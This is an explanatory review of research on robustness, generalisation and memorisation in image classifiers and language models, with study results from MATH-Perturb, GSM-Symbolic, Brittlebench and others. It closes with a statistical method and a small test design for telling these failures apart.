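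The foundation models generally beat the ResNets on both robustness and generalisation, but the foundation models' rankings on the two only partly overlapped. Virchow2 and UNI2 were among the best on both, while EXAONEPath stood out only for robustness and the H-Optimus models only for generalisation. Increasing model size stopped improving robustness beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and generalisation beyond about 600 million.

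This suggests that good initial training on tissue images helps with both failures, and that something else affects each one separately. But foundation models differ from ResNets in data, design and size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helps. The robustness score also includes changes so strong that the altered images are no longer near copies of the originals.

### Predicting failures from ordinary tests

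If the two failures had a single cause, a measure that predicts how well a network handles ordinary test images should also predict how well it handles altered ones. To check this, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many versions of three small networks on CIFAR-10. They computed a range of measures for each version, such as sharpness, which is how much the network's errors grow when its adjustable values change slightly. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, the small-image counterparts of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

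Measures that predicted the gap between training accuracy and ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap on altered pictures. The researchers also used each measure to choose one version of the network from a set, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap on altered pictures) to 1 (the largest). On average, choosing at random scored 0.394, choosing by accuracy on unaltered pictures scored 0.178, and choosing by how strongly the network reacts to small changes in its input scored 0.135. The lower score for the last method fits the idea that over-sensitivity is partly separate from ordinary accuracy, but the uncertainty intervals of 0.135 and 0.178 overlap widely.

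The study is weaker evidence about new photographs, because all of its shifted test pictures were altered copies. Its criterion was also a small gap rather than high accuracy, so a network that did badly everywhere could count as a good choice. The measures ranked similarly, but not identically, on the two altered sets.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A remedy for over-sensitivity can also make generalisation worse by lowering overall accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models, nearly all with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and type of attack. The very few that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by at most 0.4 points.

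About half of the comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one, but all 30 ImageNet comparisons use the exact design, and their average loss of accuracy is 8.5 points. This loss seems to be shrinking. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%.

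Lower accuracy on the standard test usually means lower accuracy on new photographs too. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 62.4% on ImageNet, against 76% for the ordinary version. Its effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 was only half a point, so it did about as badly there as other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Adversarial training lowers overall accuracy on unaltered images, but it improves classification of some of them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet's 50,000 unaltered validation images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 5,002 images that the ordinary version got right, but it correctly classified 2,140 (18%) of the images that the ordinary version got wrong.

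Zhang and colleagues argue that fragile patterns misled the ordinary network on these 2,140 pictures. When they removed the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the pictures from this group but added a similar number of others, so it changed which pictures the network got wrong without reducing the number of errors.

Some of this would happen anyway, because two ordinary networks trained separately also disagree on some pictures, and almost any change to a set of misclassified pictures will correct a few. But if even part of the effect is real, over-sensitivity contributes to errors on unaltered photographs. It could then also lower a network's score on a generalisation benchmark, and training on more varied photographs might not remove those errors.

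## Applying the distinction to language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text in response to a user's text, called a prompt. Its tests usually consist of questions rather than pictures, but the same distinction applies. A reworded question is nearly identical to the original, like a photograph shifted by one pixel, while a problem that needs a different method is new to the model, as a sketch is to a network trained only on photographs.

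Changing the names in a word problem does not change the answer, but changing the numbers usually does, even though the method stays the same. A model that repeats its old answer when the correct answer has changed is over-invariant. Researchers therefore have to check whether each new answer is correct rather than whether it has changed.

### Two edits to the same problem

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to the same problems. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection from American high-school competitions, and had 12 PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant usually just has different numbers, and the same method solves it and the original. The hard variant needs a different, more advanced method. Both edits had to be as small as possible and change the answer. Another annotator checked every variant.

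In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, they present in a specific order, and the first must have sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat has to present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the order and answered 1/12.

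Similar wording is a poor guide to how close a variant is to its original here. The researchers ranked all 279 originals against each variant using a standard measure of text similarity. The correct original almost always came first, for hard variants as well as simple ones. A cut-off based on this measure would count the hard variants as near copies, although they need a new method.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, which had to reason step by step without running code. The table gives accuracy for six of them.

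| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Seventeen of the 18 models lost at most about 7 points on the simple variants, and some lost nothing. On the hard variants, all 18 did worse than on the originals, by between 5 and 32 points. (The paper's headline drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini is from the simple variants to the hard ones. From the originals it is 15.8.)

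The models therefore did much better on near copies than on new problems. But the annotators deliberately made the hard variants harder, so the larger drop reflects both novelty and difficulty. Even a student who had learned every method involved might do worse on them.

The errors are better evidence that familiarity contributed. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's to memorisation, such as using the original method where it no longer applied. With so few cases, the true share could easily be from 20% to 60%. In 9 of its 60 errors on the hard variants, o1-mini gave the correct answer to the original problem, which is over-invariance in the strict sense.

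The researchers also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, which is an easy way to supply missing data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 77.1% on the simple variants but only from 39.4% to 43.0% on the hard ones. A random example from the same branch of mathematics raised accuracy on the simple variants only to 63.1%, so GPT-4o must have used the original problem's solution. For o1-mini, adding the solution corrected 24 answers on the hard variants but made 24 correct ones wrong, so its accuracy didn't change.

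### Changed names, numbers and formats

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which superficial changes to prompt formatting sometimes had an enormous effect on performance. Other work they cite found large effects from changing the letter case or the separators between parts of a prompt.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. They suspected that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data, and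 hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning.

Larger numbers are one explanation for part of the drop. In one template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* estimates that this change would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point reduction is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates.

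Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, allowing for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent evidence. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models, and for four of those it stopped being significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers in the questions. The other models may still have been affected, because a test built on 100 original questions can easily miss a small drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

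The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) was that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% when questions included an irrelevant clause, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each could reasonably affect the answer. The drop was about as large as in 2024 across all 945 usable clauses, but only between 0 and 2 points for the 117 that GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

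Better models can't explain this, because both studies included GPT-4o. Many of the clauses were probably ambiguous, so a different answer was reasonable and did not show over-sensitivity. However, a language model chose the questions and may have kept those that are clear to language models, so human judges would be a better check. Claude, as a second judge, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with its selection too.

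### Rewordings in 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made harmless changes to six multiple-choice tests. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases checked, the question kept all the information it needed. The table shows how many points of accuracy two commercial models lost, averaged over the six tests.

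| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind, so a typical change does less damage. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Rewording may look harmless for Claude partly because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which may have made the questions more uniform and easier.

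The study also reports that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This sounds worse than it is. The measure compares two quantities:

V(prompt) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and V(total) = p̄(1 − p̄).

Here pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, and p̄ is its overall accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 75% of the questions right, always gets 15% wrong, and gets the other 10% right in half of their versions. Then V(prompt) is 0.025 and V(total) is 0.16, so the prompt accounts for 16% of the variance. If the model learns to answer the 15% correctly in every version, V(total) falls to 0.0475 and the share rises to 53%. The number of unstable questions has not changed, so a high share may only mean that the model gets almost everything else right.

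Results from other studies vary widely, partly because the studies change the inputs in different ways. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested keyboard typos on 100 questions per task. GPT-5.4's score fell from 95% to 79% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. In its "thinking" mode, the model lost an average of 14.7 points across tasks, so more reasoning did not protect it against typos.

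Careful rewording seems to do less harm. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between courses of action, used one language model to reword 285 questions and two others to judge each rewording separately. The two judges rejected 23 between them. On the remaining 262, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices.

Similar overall rates can still hide changed answers. *PersistBench* (2026) reworded 50 prompts and found that GPT-5.2 still failed on 52% of them in one of its tests, but these may not all be the prompts it failed before the rewording. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses to measure sensitivity, can likewise be low even when individual answers change.

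*Hallucination-R1* (2026) avoids this by testing five rewordings of each question that a model first answered correctly. Many of the answers became wrong at least once, even with larger models. But if each answer had an independent 4% chance of changing each time the model was asked, 18% of answers would change at least once in five attempts without any rewording.

### Slightly altered images

Image-and-text models answer questions about pictures, so researchers can alter either the picture or the question. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked one such model whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture by two pixels changed the model's answer from yes to no. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 19% of 560 pictures, and at least one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%.

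Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with similar changes in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. They used multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, which avoids the randomness of generated text. For Qwen3-VL-2B, 6.2% of the shifted copies changed the answer, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one shifted copy that did. Rotation changed 12.2% of answers.

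Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points across the 27,944 shifted copies, although 4.7% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The shifts made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right.

Larger models did not give more consistent answers. Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 47% to 53% between its 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions, but the share of pictures with at least one changed answer also rose, from 47% to 67%. Zimmerli and colleagues found the opposite for most image models. However, the 67% includes pictures with text such as "Answer is X" written across them, and following a false instruction is a different fault from reacting to a small shift.

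Changes of order and wording also affect models' answers about medical images. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models which side a lesion was on. Reversing the order of the images changed GPT-5.4's answer in 22% or 28% of cases, depending on the type of scan, and rewording the question changed it in 14% or 13%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were between 9% and 14%.

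### Is the problem new to the model?

Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a problem is new to a model. *MathArena* (2025) reports significant contamination of AIME 2024, a well-known American mathematics competition, for most leading models. It uses problems from more recent competitions instead. Keeping a test private also prevents leaks, but then outsiders can't check the results.

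Using recent or private problems rules out copies in the training data, but the data may still include the methods needed to solve them. A problem written yesterday may need a technique that appears in thousands of textbooks, just as CLIP's training data contained millions of sketches but few copies of the test sketches. The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* need different methods from the original problems, but nobody outside OpenAI can say which of those methods were new to o1-mini.

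### When the original score is too high

Memorisation is a third possible cause of a drop in score after a small change, besides missing data and over-sensitivity. If a model has memorised the answer to a published question, it may no longer benefit from that memory when the question is reworded or its numbers are changed. In that case, the original score was too high. The first version of DAmageNet had the same weakness, because its original images came from ImageNet's training set.

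*MATH-Perturb* tested MetaMath-13B on problems from the MATH dataset and on simple variants of them. On 164 problems from MATH's training set, the model scored 32.3% on the originals but only 7.3% on the variants. On 115 problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the variants. Its real ability on problems this hard was probably about 7% in both sets, with memorisation accounting for the higher score on the training originals.

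GPT-4o showed a weaker version of this pattern, losing 7.9 points on problems from the training part and 0.9 on those from the test part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test part than on the training part, so memorised training problems can't explain its drop, although test problems may have leaked as well.

Changing the numbers in a question is a stronger check for memorisation than rewording it. A model that has memorised the answer may still give it when the question is reworded, but that answer is wrong once the numbers change. The new numbers should have as many digits as the old ones, or arithmetic errors will look like memorisation.

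### How many answers change anyway

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but lowering the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which repeated runs with identical settings gave different responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of Huang and colleagues' 20 runs of the round-table problem.

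A stable overall score doesn't rule this out. *TriggerBench* (2026) ran GPT-4.1 three times on 260 prompts, and the score varied by about one point, but a larger share of the individual answers may have changed. Repeating identical prompts and counting how many answers change gives a baseline for this variation. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends ten or more runs to establish it. Romanou and colleagues used only one run per prompt, so they describe their measure of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

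Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, repeats them word for word as a baseline, and then asks reworded versions. Between the two identical runs, 40 answers (4%) switch between right and wrong. Between the first run and the reworded one, 70 (7%) switch. Without the baseline, the researcher would attribute all 70 changes to the rewording, but about 40 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves an excess of about 30 (3 percentage points).

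This excess does not mean that rewording affected exactly 30 questions. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly in its original form, and q the chance after rewording. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the reworded version with probability 2q(1 − q). An original and a reworded run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

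excess = (p − q)².

The researcher should therefore rerun the reworded questions too. If 4% of those answers also change, the average of (p − q)² over all questions is 0.03. Rewording could completely reverse the result on 30 questions, or it could move 120 questions between a certain right answer and an even chance, half of them in each direction. It therefore affects at least 30 questions, and possibly several times as many.

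The excess could also be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, its 95% interval extends up to 2 points either way, so the effect is probably real. With 100 questions, the interval could extend more than 6 points either way, so changes in 4 and 7 answers would not show an effect.

### Building a small test

A test with original, reworded and new problems can separate most of these explanations:

1. Collect 200 published questions and write 200 similar ones that have never been online.
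2. Reword all 400 without changing any facts or numbers. Have two people compare each pair, and discard it if either thinks the answer could differ.
3. For each original, write a new problem that needs a different method. Ask people who know both methods to solve the two, and keep only pairs that they find equally hard.
4. Run every prompt at least twice with the same settings.

With 400 questions, an excess of 3 points over the reruns could still be chance, but an excess of 6 points would be hard to explain by chance. Each half has only 200 questions, so it can show only larger effects. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual formulas give error bars that are much too narrow for small tests, so borderline results need more questions.

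| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rewordings change about as many answers as reruns do | No over-sensitivity large enough for the test to detect |
| Rewordings change clearly more answers than reruns do, for published and unpublished questions alike | Over-sensitivity |
| Rewordings lower accuracy on published questions only | Memorised answers |
| Rewordings do little, but accuracy is much lower on the new problems | Poor generalisation, perhaps because of missing data |
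| The model often gives the original's answer to the new problem | Over-invariance, perhaps because it memorised the original |

Several of these can occur together. A model may have memorised some published questions and also be over-sensitive. Rewording then lowers accuracy on both halves, but more on the published half.

If the model fails mainly on the new problems, the researcher can test for missing data by adding a worked example of the required method to the prompt. An equally long example of an unrelated method serves as the control. If only the relevant example raises the score, the model could carry out the method but did not find it without help. If neither example helps, the cause may be something other than a missing method, such as repeated errors in long calculations.
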